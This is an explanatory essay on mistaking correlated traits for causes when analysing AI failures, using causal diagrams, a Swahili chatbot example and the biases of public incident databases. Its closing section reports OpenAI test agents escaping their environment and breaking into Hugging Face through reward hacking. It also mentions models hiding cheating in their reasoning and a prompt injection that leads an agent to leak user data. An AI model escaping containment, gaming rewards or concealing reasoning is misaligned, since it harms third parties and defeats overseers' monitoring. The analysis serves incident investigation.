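# Mistaking correlated traits for causes of AI safety failures in field data

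## How a correlated trait comes to look like a cause

Failures of AI systems in public use often cluster around a language, a group of users, a topic or a date. Investigators who see such a cluster tend to assume that whatever the failures share is causing them. Sometimes they are right, but in many cases the shared trait is only correlated with the real cause, and addressing the trait does not reduce the failures.

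A *failure* here is an output or action that breaks the safety or quality standard the analyst has set. A *trait* is a recorded attribute that correlates with failures. A *mechanism* is the process that produces the failure, such as a faulty server route, a training reward that favoured the wrong behaviour, or an input that reached the model incomplete. Telling traits from mechanisms is a problem much older than AI. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, traces one version of it in the statistical literature back to 1899. Analysts of AI failures borrow most of their concepts from statistics and epidemiology.

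### Field data and the questions analysts ask of them

*Field data* are records of an AI system in real use, as opposed to test results. Deployment logs hold all or a sample of the conversations, along with the time, the model version and perhaps a few facts about the user. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a second language model, called a *judge model*, often labels the ones that contain a failure. User feedback consists of ratings and complaints from people who chose to send them. Incident reports are written accounts of particular failures, and their writers may already have settled on a suspected cause.

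None of these records comes from an experiment. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, list problems with logs of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). The operator's existing rules decided which request got which treatment, only some outputs are ever labeled, and the human or machine judge may err consistently in one direction. Their example is a router, which assigns each query to one of several models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, a plain comparison of logged results can make that model look worse. Collecting more logs of the same kind reduces the margin of uncertainty but does not remove the error.

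Field data can often show where failures occur, for example what share of Swahili conversations fail. That may be all a team needs to decide where to send its human reviewers, but to decide what to repair, it needs to know how many failures would remain after a given change. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, distinguishes associational inference, which describes how values go together in a population, from causal inference, which compares what would happen to the same unit under different treatments.

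Holland also advises theorists of causation not to start from an effect and look for its cause, because the answer keeps changing as knowledge grows. For example, bacteria are considered the cause of a disease until somebody finds the toxins they produce, and later the chemical reactions behind the toxins. Incident reports start from an effect. The writer has one failure to explain and must decide how far back to trace its cause.

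### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Causal diagrams, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, help an analyst decide how to handle a third factor. The right choice depends on how the arrows connect that factor to the trait and the failure.

A *confounder* influences both the trait and the failure, so that they correlate without one causing the other:

trait ← confounder → failure

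The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example in which people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake with a headache because drinking the night before leads to both. The association disappears among people who drank the same amount.

A *mediator* is a step on the path by which the trait brings about the failure:

trait → mediator → failure

Suppose a drug protects the heart only by producing a certain chemical in the blood. A doctor who compares patients with equal levels of the chemical will see no benefit from the drug, even though it works.

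A *collider* is a factor that two others influence:

trait → collider ← failure

Selecting cases by a collider, which is a shared effect of two causes, makes those causes correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. In Pearl's example, two coins are tossed independently and a witness says that at least one came up tails. Learning that one coin came up heads then tells us that the other came up tails. A file containing only user complaints is selected in this way if both a user's language and the failure itself affect whether the user complains.

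*Adjustment* means comparing cases that are alike on chosen factors, through stratification, matching, weighting or regression. To estimate a trait's total effect, the analyst should adjust for confounders but not for mediators or colliders. This is hard to do because the columns in a log aren't labeled as confounders, mediators or colliders.

### English and Swahili: a worked example

A hypothetical chatbot has logs of 100,000 conversations, 80,000 in English and 20,000 in Swahili. About 10% of the English conversations and 60% of the Swahili ones are about medicine. In both languages, 5% of answers in medical conversations break the safety standard, for instance by leaving out a drug warning, compared with 0.5% in all other conversations.

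| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Failures among them | 400 (5%) | 600 (5%) |
| Other conversations | 72,000 | 8,000 |
| Failures among them | 360 (0.5%) | 40 (0.5%) |
| All conversations | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| All failures | 760 (0.95%) | 640 (3.2%) |

A dashboard that splits failures by language would show a rate of 3.2% for Swahili and 0.95% for English, a ratio of 3.4. With 20,000 Swahili conversations, a gap that large is not plausibly due to chance. Yet within each topic, the two languages have exactly the same failure rate. The overall Swahili rate is higher because a larger share of the Swahili conversations are medical, and medical conversations fail more often.

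To compare the languages fairly, the analyst can calculate the failure rate each would have with the topic mix of the whole log, which is 20% medical and 80% other. For both English and Swahili, this rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%. This adjustment, called standardisation, removes the gap completely here.

Two different probabilities are in play. P(failure | Swahili) is the failure rate among the conversations that happened to be in Swahili. P(failure | do(Swahili)) is the rate that would result if somebody set the language of every conversation to Swahili and left whatever normally determines the language with no say in the matter. Written out, they differ only in their weights:

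P(failure | Swahili) = Σ P(failure | Swahili, topic) × P(topic | Swahili)

P(failure | do(Swahili)) = Σ P(failure | Swahili, topic) × P(topic)

Both rates are sums over topics, but the raw rate weights each topic by its share of Swahili conversations, while the interventional rate weights it by its share of all conversations.

Potential outcomes are another notation for the same idea. Each conversation has two, the result it would have in Swahili and the result it would have in English, and the effect of language on that conversation is the difference between them. Only one of the two occurs, so an analyst can at best estimate the average difference over many conversations.

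The formula with do is valid under what Pearl calls the back-door criterion. Language must not influence topic, and holding topic fixed must block every path between language and failure that begins with an arrow pointing into language. Both conditions are claims about the world, and they would hold if bilingual users wrote to the chatbot in English about work and switched to Swahili for questions about illness, since topic would then influence language. They would also hold if a health charity had brought the chatbot to Swahili-speaking clinics. The path would be language ← charity → topic → failure, and fixing topic blocks it even if the logs don't mention the charity. An unrecorded factor, such as how ill the users are, could violate the second condition, and an analyst can calculate how strong it would have to be.

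The same pattern appears in real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes early Covid-19 figures in which a larger share of people with known cases died in Italy than in China, even though the share was larger in China within every age group. This was possible only because a larger share of Italy's cases were in age groups with higher death rates. Anyone who looked for faults in Italian hospitals because of the overall figure would have been trying to explain a difference that came from patients' ages.

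### The same numbers with a different story

The same table could describe a different case, with "cut off" replacing "medical" and every number unchanged. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and can take in only a limited number at once. Suppose that Swahili text uses more tokens than English text of the same meaning, and that the chatbot drops the start of any conversation that exceeds its limit. It cuts off 60% of Swahili conversations and 10% of English ones. The lost text might include a user's mention that she is pregnant. Of the conversations that lose their start, 5% end in a failure, compared with 0.5% of those that stay whole.

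The premise about tokens is realistic. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) counted tokens per word in 20 African languages, including Swahili, and divided each count by the number of tokens per word in English. With the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, the median ratio was 1.88 and the highest was 8.92, for N'Ko, a West African script. Somide used parallel texts, in which each sentence has the same meaning in every language, so differences in subject matter cannot explain the result. According to Somide, the consequences include higher cost, slower answers and earlier truncation of the conversation history. A ratio of 1.88 leads to truncation only in a product whose conversations come near the length limit, and this has to be checked for each product.

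In this version, the cut-off is a mediator, meaning that language affects whether a conversation is cut off, which in turn affects whether it fails. An analyst who adjusts for the cut-off will again find a ratio of 1 and may report that language makes no difference. But if the 20,000 Swahili conversations had arrived in English, the system would have cut off 2,000 of them instead of 12,000, and 190 would have failed instead of 640. The adjustment hides the other 450 failures, which Swahili speakers suffered because they wrote in Swahili.

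The two stories agree on everything in the log and disagree about what would happen under a change:

| Failures per 100,000 conversations | Topic story | Cut-off story |
|---|---|---|
| As logged | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Every conversation in English | 1,400 | 950 |
| Every conversation in Swahili | 1,400 | 3,200 |

Statisticians took a long time to accept that data alone cannot settle whether to use the combined table or the separate ones. In Pearl's account, Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed in 1981 that the right choice for the same figures can depend on the context, but they declined to explain this in causal terms because the concept did not seem well defined to them. Pearce and Lawlor (2017), in *Causal inference—so much more than statistics*, retell a textbook version. A drug appears to lower survival overall but raise it among men and among women, and the separate tables are right.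 If the label "gender" is changed to "blood pressure after treatment" and every figure stays the same, the combined table is right, because the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. Pearce and Lawlor class blood pressure as a collider because, they say, recovery affects it too, whereas Pearl's diagram has it as a mediator. Adjusting for blood pressure is wrong under either diagram, but if experts draw such a small example differently, they may also disagree about larger ones.

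D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, built four small datasets to make the same point with continuous variables. In each, regressing the outcome on the exposure gives a slope of 1, and the exposure has a correlation of 0.7 with a third factor. Readers cannot distinguish the four datasets using summary statistics or plots. Where the third factor is a confounder, the true effect is 0.5, and adjusting for the factor recovers it. Where the factor is a collider, the true effect is 1, and adjusting wrongly gives 0.55. Where the factor is a mediator, the total effect is 1, and adjusting gives 0, which is correct only for the part of the effect that bypasses the mediator. In the fourth dataset, two hidden causes both influence the third factor, and adjusting for it gives an estimate of 0.88 when the true effect is 1.

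Knowing which factors came first removes some of the danger. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues show that adjusting only for factors measured before the exposure gives the right answer in three of their four cases, all but the one with hidden causes. Timestamps in logs help establish this order, but a column can contain information from later than its timestamp suggests. For example, if a judge model assigns the topic label after reading a whole conversation, the label may partly reflect the chatbot's answer.

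Choosing between the topic explanation and the cut-off explanation requires evidence from outside the table. AI developers are better placed to get it than most epidemiologists, because they can look up the exact text that reached the model and see whether its beginning is missing. They can also run an experiment by repeating the same requests in the other language.

A plausible mechanism still needs testing, because it may be just another correlated trait. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the number of tokens per word with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in African languages, which measures quality rather than safety. They fitted 50 regressions, one for each combination of ten models and five school subjects. The newest model was from early 2025. All 50 slopes were negative, meaning that more tokens per word went with lower accuracy, and 12 remained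 significant after correction for the number of tests. Lundin and colleagues do not conclude that splitting words into more tokens makes models less accurate, because languages with little training text also tend to get more tokens per word, and their study does not separate the two. Scarce training data could be a confounder here, as topic was for language.

### Whether a trait can be a cause

The discussion so far has treated language as something one could switch. That is reasonable for a piece of text, since a translator can do it. It is less clear what it would mean to switch a person's language community, sex or ethnicity, and many of the traits that correlate with failures are of this kind.

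Holland, who had coined the motto "no causation without manipulation" with Donald Rubin, held that something can be a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment. Coaching qualifies in "She did well on the exam because she was coached", since one can compare her result with the result she would have had without coaching. Holland rejects the causal reading of "She did well on the exam because she is a woman". He argues that she would have to become a different unit for the attribute to change, so there is no second potential outcome to compare with her result, and the sentence can only mean that women on average did better than men.

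The language column in a log can be read as a treatment, in Holland's sense, or as an attribute, depending on the unit of analysis. If the unit is a request, its language is a treatment, and "this request failed because it was in Swahili" is a causal claim that may be true or false. If the unit is the person who sent it, "Swahili speaker" is an attribute, and the corresponding sentence is a statement of association.

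Pearce and Lawlor reject the restriction of causes to things people can intervene on. They follow Pearl in counting one variable as a cause of another if the second depends on the first for its value. States such as ethnicity, sex and obesity then count as causes. Sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, while other states have effects only in certain surroundings, for example where there is racism. They grant that states and actions are prone to different biases, but see this as a difference between kinds of causes.

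Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that nobody can assign a race, but propose treating race as a bundle of separable elements, some of which can vary. Slides for a lecture by Wasow, Wasow and Sen (2025), *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, list three difficulties the proposal addresses: race is hard to manipulate, almost everything measurable about a person comes after it, and its definition is unstable. A surname is one such element. According to the slides, about 90% of Americans named Washington are Black and 98% of those named Yoder are White, but an experimenter can put either name on a form.

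Sen and Wasow recommend two designs, one that measures the effect of exposing somebody to a cue of the trait and one that compares members of the group who differ in some element of the trait that can change. "Being a Swahili speaker" combines the language of the text, its token count, the names in it, the user's country and the subjects that people there ask about. A researcher studying the chatbot could apply the first design by altering a name in otherwise identical requests. For the second, the researcher could compare Swahili speakers who write in Swahili with those who write in English, though the people who choose English may differ in other ways. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, had already suggested studying the perception of a trait instead of the trait itself, which also gives the treatment a definite time. For a chatbot, that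 is when the model receives the text from which it could infer the user's group.

Critics doubt that the separate components of race, as Sen and Wasow describe them, add up to race itself. *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, a 2014 blog post on their working paper, endorses the approach but observes that it manipulates the conditions under which people encounter race, not race itself. The philosopher Lily Hu goes further. As *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) relates, she argues that it is incoherent to imagine changing a person's race while holding everything else about them constant, because race shapes the rest. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, by Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), defends the idea that race itself can cause worse treatment. It treats race as a high-level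 abstraction of its constituents, which lets a causal model include race as a cause at that level.

The critics' objection has limited force for someone repairing a chatbot, who can only change individual components such as the token limit, the training text or the handling of names. It has more force against a claim that a group suffers no disadvantage, because a researcher may find that each component has no effect by itself and still miss the effect of the combination.

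The dispute has a practical side, because the question determines what to adjust for.

| Question | Hold fixed | Let vary |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often do Swahili speakers meet a failure? | Nothing | Everything |
| Would the same request fail less often in English? | Topic | Language, and with it tokens and cut-offs |
| Would Swahili still do worse if the system kept every input whole? | Topic and cut-off | Language |
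| Does a name common among Swahili speakers change the answer? | Language and content of the request | The name |

Topic is a confounder in the question about the same request, but it can be a mediator in other questions. Suppose someone asks how belonging to the Swahili-speaking community affects failure, and its members bring medical questions to a chatbot because doctors are scarce where they live. Topic then lies on the path from group to failure, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect in question. Health researchers have the same problem with income and education. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, a review of such studies, explains that the racial difference remaining after adjustment is an unconfounded effect if socioeconomic position is a confounder, but only a direct effect if it is a mediator. Which view fits may depend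 on timing, since position at birth can be a confounder while position in adulthood is more plausibly a mediator.

Answering the question about whole inputs requires estimating what Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, call a controlled direct effect. They warn that the common shortcut of controlling for the intermediate step can bias the estimate. In the chatbot example, an English conversation must run very long before the system cuts it off, while a shorter one is enough in Swahili. If long conversations tend to be complicated, and complicated ones fail more often anyway, then the English conversations that were cut off are on average harder than the Swahili ones. Comparing only cut-off conversations therefore makes Swahili look better than it should. The cut-off is both a mediator for language and a collider between language and length, so the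 analyst has to account for length as well.

### What a wrong explanation costs

A fix aimed at a correlated trait can leave the cause of the failures in place. Suppose the topic explanation is true, but the developer sees that the failure rate is 3.4 times as high in Swahili as in English and adds a Swahili safety filter that does nothing about medical advice. Medical answers would still fail 5% of the time, and total failures would stay at 1,400. Withdrawing the chatbot from Swahili speakers would remove 640 failures from the dashboard, along with 20,000 conversations, but the 400 medical failures in English would remain. If the medical share of English use then grew from 10% to 30%, the English failure rate would rise from 0.95% to 1.85% with no change in the model. Reducing the medical failure rate to the 0.5% seen in other topics would cut the original total to 500.

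If the cut-off explanation is true, an analyst who adjusts for cut-offs and stops investigating leaves the 450 extra Swahili failures in place. A developer who blames Swahili would prevent some failures. Translating every Swahili message flawlessly into English before the model reads it would lower the total from 1,400 to 950, and the drop would look like proof that the language was at fault. But the system would still discard the start of one conversation in ten, and 500 of those 10,000 conversations would still fail. Keeping every input whole would lower the total to 500 and also protect users of languages that the chatbot has yet to add. One of those might be Amharic, which takes 7.4 times as many tokens as English, according to Somide.

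## Which failures get recorded, and what the record names as the cause

The chatbot example relied on a log of every conversation, with every failure marked. Most people who study AI failures have no such log and work from public incident databases, which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news stories. One of the largest is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which has taken submissions since 2019. Its editors count any alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system as an incident. Others are the AIAAIC repository, which also covers controversies about AI and algorithms, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

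A database of AI safety failures can mislead readers about causes because the failures in it are unrepresentative and the recorded causes are often guesses.

### Six stages between a failure and a database entry

Before a failure appears in a public database, somebody has to notice it, connect it with an AI system and record it. Then somebody has to publish the record, a submitter has to find it, and an editor has to decide that it fits the database's definition. A trait can change the odds of any of these steps without affecting whether the system fails.

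Small differences at each stage multiply. Suppose failures pass each of the six stages 80% of the time when the user writes in English and 70% when the user writes in Swahili. Out of 1,000 failures in each language, about 262 English ones and 118 Swahili ones reach the database.

Sudden, visible failures are the easiest to notice. A car hitting a parked fire engine is clearly a failure, but a medical answer that omits a drug warning may look complete to the person reading it. Some harms show up only when many cases are compared. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of YouTube recommendations that allegedly sent more election-fraud content to viewers who already doubted the result. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), databases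 built from news stories contain too many acute, dramatic events and too few chronic or diffuse ones.

People can notice a failure without knowing that AI caused it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, went to the police about a July 2026 break-in to its systems before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. People may also never learn that they were dealing with AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) mentions customers who used stock images without knowing that AI had generated them. In 9.4% of the AIID incidents studied in that paper, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes. A chatbot that displays its brand name is much easier to blame than a scoring model inside a benefits office.

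Whether anyone records a failure depends partly on whom it affects. Agarwal and Nene (2025) point out in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that reporting to the AIID and AIAAIC is voluntary and brings no reward. People who have spare time and know where to complain are more likely to report failures, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots have a similar problem. Companies keep logs, but Paeth and colleagues note that these may not cover the relevant behaviour and may be destroyed or corrupted.

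Disclosure varies widely between industries. After the first pedestrian death in a crash with an autonomous vehicle, regulators published their investigations, and a researcher identified 24 sources of risk from the reports. Most incidents in the AIID have had no such investigation. From 2023 its editors tried to fill the gap by tagging official responses from developers and deployers. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports with this tag and found that only five met the database's own definition of a response. In those five, the companies acknowledged the failure and promised to improve, but gave too little technical detail for others to learn from. Causes are therefore best documented where there is an independent investigator, and a tally of well-explained failures will over-represent transport.

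### What submitters find and what editors accept

Once a story is public, its chance of entering the AIID depends on a small number of people. Agarwal and Nene counted 657 incidents in the database in May 2024 and found that seven submitters accounted for just over 70% of them. One of the seven is "Anonymous", which may be many people, and another is the AIAAIC repository. Four named individuals submitted about half of all incidents.

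In March 2025, when the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, Richards and colleagues also found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The most prolific submitters are or were editors of the database, and their interests can look like patterns in AI failures. For example, seven incidents concern ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues caution that police systems may be prominent because of sampling, since a small team of editors submitted many of those reports. The number of reports about an incident is also a poor measure of public attention. One prolific submitter described ending the search for articles when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

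The reports are almost all in English. In Agarwal and Nene's count, *The Guardian* supplied the most, with 143, followed by *The Verge* with 95 and *The New York Times* with 94. The AIID had no field for the country of an incident, but AIAAIC did, and 46.9% of its 905 incidents concerned the United States alone, compared with 2.3% for India. This 20-fold gap could come from heavier use of AI in the United States, the number of journalists who cover technology there or the language they write in, and the database can't be used to separate these explanations from one another or from a higher failure rate.

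AI incident databases differ in scope. The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires actual harm or a breach of rights, whereas the AIID also includes near harms and allegations. AIAAIC lists scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions, which Agarwal and Nene say would not meet the OECD's definition. A researcher who switches databases may see a change in the types of failure that is due entirely to the definitions.

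Reporting laws cover a narrower range of failures. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a few frontier developers. Mengesha and colleagues describe these two laws as covering only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, so missing drug warnings in Swahili would normally fall outside both. None of the three laws requires authorities to publish the reports they receive.

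### Missing denominators

Suppose two groups of users each experience 1,000 failures. Group A reports 20% of them and group B reports 5%. The database then holds 200 failures from A and 50 from B, so A appears to have had four times as many failures.

The total amount of use is usually missing too. If A had 100,000 conversations and B had 20,000, the group with fewer entries in the database actually has the higher failure rate:

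| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 (1%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| Share of failures reported | 20% | 5% |
| Failures in the database | 200 | 50 |
| Failures in the database per 100 conversations | 0.2 | 0.25 |

An analyst who finds out how much each group uses the system can calculate the bottom row. It no longer makes A look worse, but it shows a ratio of 1.25 when the true ratio is 5. The share of failures that people report is still missing from the calculation:

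recorded failures = use × failure rate × share recorded

A database gives only the number of recorded failures. To compare failure rates between groups, the analyst also needs to know how much use each group had and what share of its failures was recorded, or at least bounds on how many went unreported.

### A correlation that the recording rule creates

Missing denominators distort estimates of how often a group suffers failures. Selective recording can also make two features of the failures correlate when both affect whether a failure enters the database, which makes entry a collider.

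In a hypothetical set of 1,000 failures, 10% are severe and half are in English. Severity is independent of language, so 10% of the English failures are severe, as are 10% of the failures in other languages. Editors record a failure if it is severe or in English, and they never hear about the rest.

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failures | 50, all recorded | 50, all recorded |
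| Minor failures | 450, all recorded | 450, none recorded |
| Severe share of all failures | 10% | 10% |
| Severe share of recorded failures | 10% | 100% |

Every failure outside English in the database is severe, compared with one in ten in English, because nobody recorded the 450 minor failures in other languages. Somebody who has only the database might wrongly conclude that the system is far more dangerous in those languages and look for the reason in its training data.

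Real selection is less strict than this, but it can have the same effect. Suppose there are 50 severe and 450 minor failures in English, and the same numbers in other languages combined. Suppose also that the database records 60% of severe failures in English and 40% in other languages, and 20% and 2% of minor ones. It would hold 30 severe and 90 minor failures in English, and 20 severe and 9 minor failures in other languages. The severe share would be 25% in English and 69% elsewhere.

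The distortion depends on how much severity raises a failure's chance of being recorded. In this version, severity triples that chance in English and multiplies it by 20 in other languages. If it tripled the chance in every language, the severe share would be 25% in both columns, which is too high but still allows a fair comparison. The effect seems likely to be uneven in the AIID, given where its reports come from. An English-language newspaper has little reason to cover a minor failure in Swahili, though it may well cover a death.

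### Why rising counts are hard to read

The formula for recorded failures also applies to a single database over time. If this year's count is double last year's, people may be using AI more, the systems may be failing more often, or a larger share of failures may be reaching the database. That share can grow when journalists take an interest and when such interest leads people to test for failures nobody had looked for.

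In one detailed safety example, Mengesha and colleagues asked how often a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users in the United States sought support for them. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD's monitor. After they removed duplicates and articles that described the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

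The AIID had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of the 12 described safety tests, in which people deliberately tried to provoke a bad response. Another three were general accounts covering many conversations, and two of these raised the estimated number of harms for 2025 to between 10,014 and 110,025. An analyst using this database could therefore report an increase from 2 to 12 by counting entries, or from 2 to as many as 110,025 by counting estimated harms.

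Mengesha and colleagues then estimated use and harm separately, using other sources, mostly figures published by OpenAI. By their estimate, American users had 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but because use tripled, the share with a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%.

That result depends heavily on figures from OpenAI. Mengesha and colleagues used them to estimate both how often these conversations happen and how good the answers are, and assumed that the same figures held for every other chatbot. Companion chatbots popular with teenagers may be quite different. When they allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues gave a weight of 58.6% to a falling rate of harm and 9.8% to a rising one, with the remainder too close to classify.

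The argument that trends are safer to interpret than levels depends on the bias staying constant, so that it cancels out when one year is compared with another. A database meets this condition only while it captures the same share of failures, and lawsuits and press coverage of chatbots and suicide would probably change that share.

### How editors code causes from news reports

An entry in the AIID begins as a description of harm. Researchers then annotate some of the entries. One scheme they use, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, covers what the system was for, which techniques it used and which technical failure led to the harm. By 2024 annotators had applied it to 188 of more than 750 incidents, according to Paeth and colleagues. Because they work from incomplete news reports, they mark each cause as "known" or "potential". They also save the passage they relied on and their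 reasoning, so others can upgrade or downgrade the label later.

Labeling causes as "known" or "potential" is useful only if people who count causes keep the two apart. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in Swahili. An annotator who knows that language models see little Swahili in training might reasonably record scarce training data as a potential cause. If annotators do the same for 50 similar reports, anyone who pools known and potential causes will find a strong link between Swahili failures and scarce training data, even if all 50 failures happened because the system cut off the start of the conversation.

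Paeth and colleagues describe four difficulties editors face when turning events into entries, one of which is time. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, it is unclear when the problematic components came into use or when the harm ended. An analyst looking for failures that cluster around a date would have to choose this incident's date more or less arbitrarily. A long incident may also span several versions of a system, each with its own technical faults.

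The same model can fail thousands of people in nearly the same way, and an editor has to decide whether to record one incident or thousands. Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) have proposed grouping such cases as "variants" if they involve the same system, similar harms and the same causes. But an editor must already know the cause to apply the last condition, and reports of car crashes, for example, often lack the technical details needed to tell a crash caused by unexpected braking from one caused by a misread stop sign.

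Harms to society as a whole are also hard to code, because there may be no identifiable victim. Some facts are unavailable because a company holds them or nobody kept them. Paeth and colleagues count causation among these facts, since editors may be unable to find out whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. This is the hardest form of the missing potential outcome problem, because there is only one case and no comparison group.

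Annotators also disagree. The developers of a second scheme, which classifies harms and comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, repeatedly revised their definitions and examples to make the labels more consistent. This reduced the disagreement but didn't eliminate it, and Paeth and colleagues attribute what remained partly to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. If one annotator codes most of the incidents from a region or an industry, that person's labeling habits will look like a property of those incidents.

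### The evidence an investigator needs

News reports rarely contain enough information to decide between two possible mechanisms. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe the information needed to do so for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers, code and online accounts. They sort possible causes into system factors, which come from how developers built the agent; contextual factors, which come from the task and its surroundings; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request.

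Contextual and system factors can be parts of the same causal chain, so identifying one doesn't rule out the other. For instance, an agent may read a web page with hidden malicious instructions and then send a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor, and the lack of a filter for such text is a system factor. Different people can fix each one.

Another of their examples shows why a transcript may not be enough to explain a failure. A customer support agent normally looks up a person's order history before giving advice. The order service limits how many requests it accepts, and when the agent reaches that limit, it gives generic advice instead. Complaints could easily cluster around busy hours or a large group of customers. In the transcript, the agent would merely seem unhelpful, so an investigator would have to see the refused request to find the mechanism.

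Ezell and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can test such explanations: activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools it used. Activity logs include the user's prompts and the agent's chain of thought, which is its written reasoning before it acts. They argue that developers and deployers should retain this material and give it to investigators who ask for it. Public databases seldom include it because it can be sensitive. The chain of thought also has limits as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models learned to hide cheating after developers penalised them for reasoning about it.

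The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI described a need to report the "chain of events" behind an incident and to analyse its root causes. Ezell and colleagues noted in August 2025 that the EU had yet to explain how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on. Measure 3.5 of the final Code, published in July 2025, requires companies to collect and analyse relevant data as they monitor models after release, but Mengesha and colleagues observe that it does not specify a method of analysis.

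*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, and that they pool their incident data. It also calls for governments to make disclosure of severe incidents mandatory. A database of insurance claims would still be selective, since it would contain only the failures of insured companies, but somebody would at least have investigated the causes it recorded.

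### The dispute over "rogue" agents

The cause given for a single event can change, as it did with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were behind it. Headlines called the agent "rogue".

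OpenAI's explanation developed over the following weeks. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the event mainly as a security issue. The company later attributed the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning that the models pursued something other than what their developers intended. A longer account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), covers several contributing factors, including reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means), difficult tasks that offered no safe way out, and the coverage of safeguards in internal tests.

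Critics dispute that the agent rebelled. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity academic, says in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it has "not gone rogue". In his view, it did what OpenAI had asked and cheated to do so. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, also rejects the word "cheating". He argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, and that journalists were too quick to adopt a story that made the company's products sound powerful.

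Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, make the most detailed case for blaming management. They base their timeline on OpenAI's own disclosures. On 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet in ways the rules did not allow. A monitoring alert followed on 27 June, and staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI put partial protections in place and resumed the work on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face took place between 10 and 13 July. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these were ordinary failures of operational and technical safeguards, and that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk supplying the company with a defence.

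Others think the sceptics are avoiding the main point. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the event the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of agents designing and carrying out such an attack, and complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge what that implies. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

Most of these accounts are compatible as causal claims, because each identifies a different change that could have prevented the event. If OpenAI had halted the test for good after the alert on 5 July, those agents would not have been running on 10 July. If the models had stayed within the limits of the test, there would probably have been no intrusion, even with the same lax supervision. The real dispute is over who was responsible and what ought to change, and calling the models "rogue" settles neither question. The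 description "resumed the test after a partial fix", unlike "rogue", gives a developer something to repair.

Nguyen and colleagues point out, however, that nearly everything known about the event comes from a few documents and one conference talk, several of them from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published their own report, but it did not assess how effective the safeguards were or how well OpenAI had investigated. Outsiders therefore have more independent evidence about what the models did than about what the people in charge decided, so anyone coding the incident from the public record will find it easier to document the models' behaviour as the cause.

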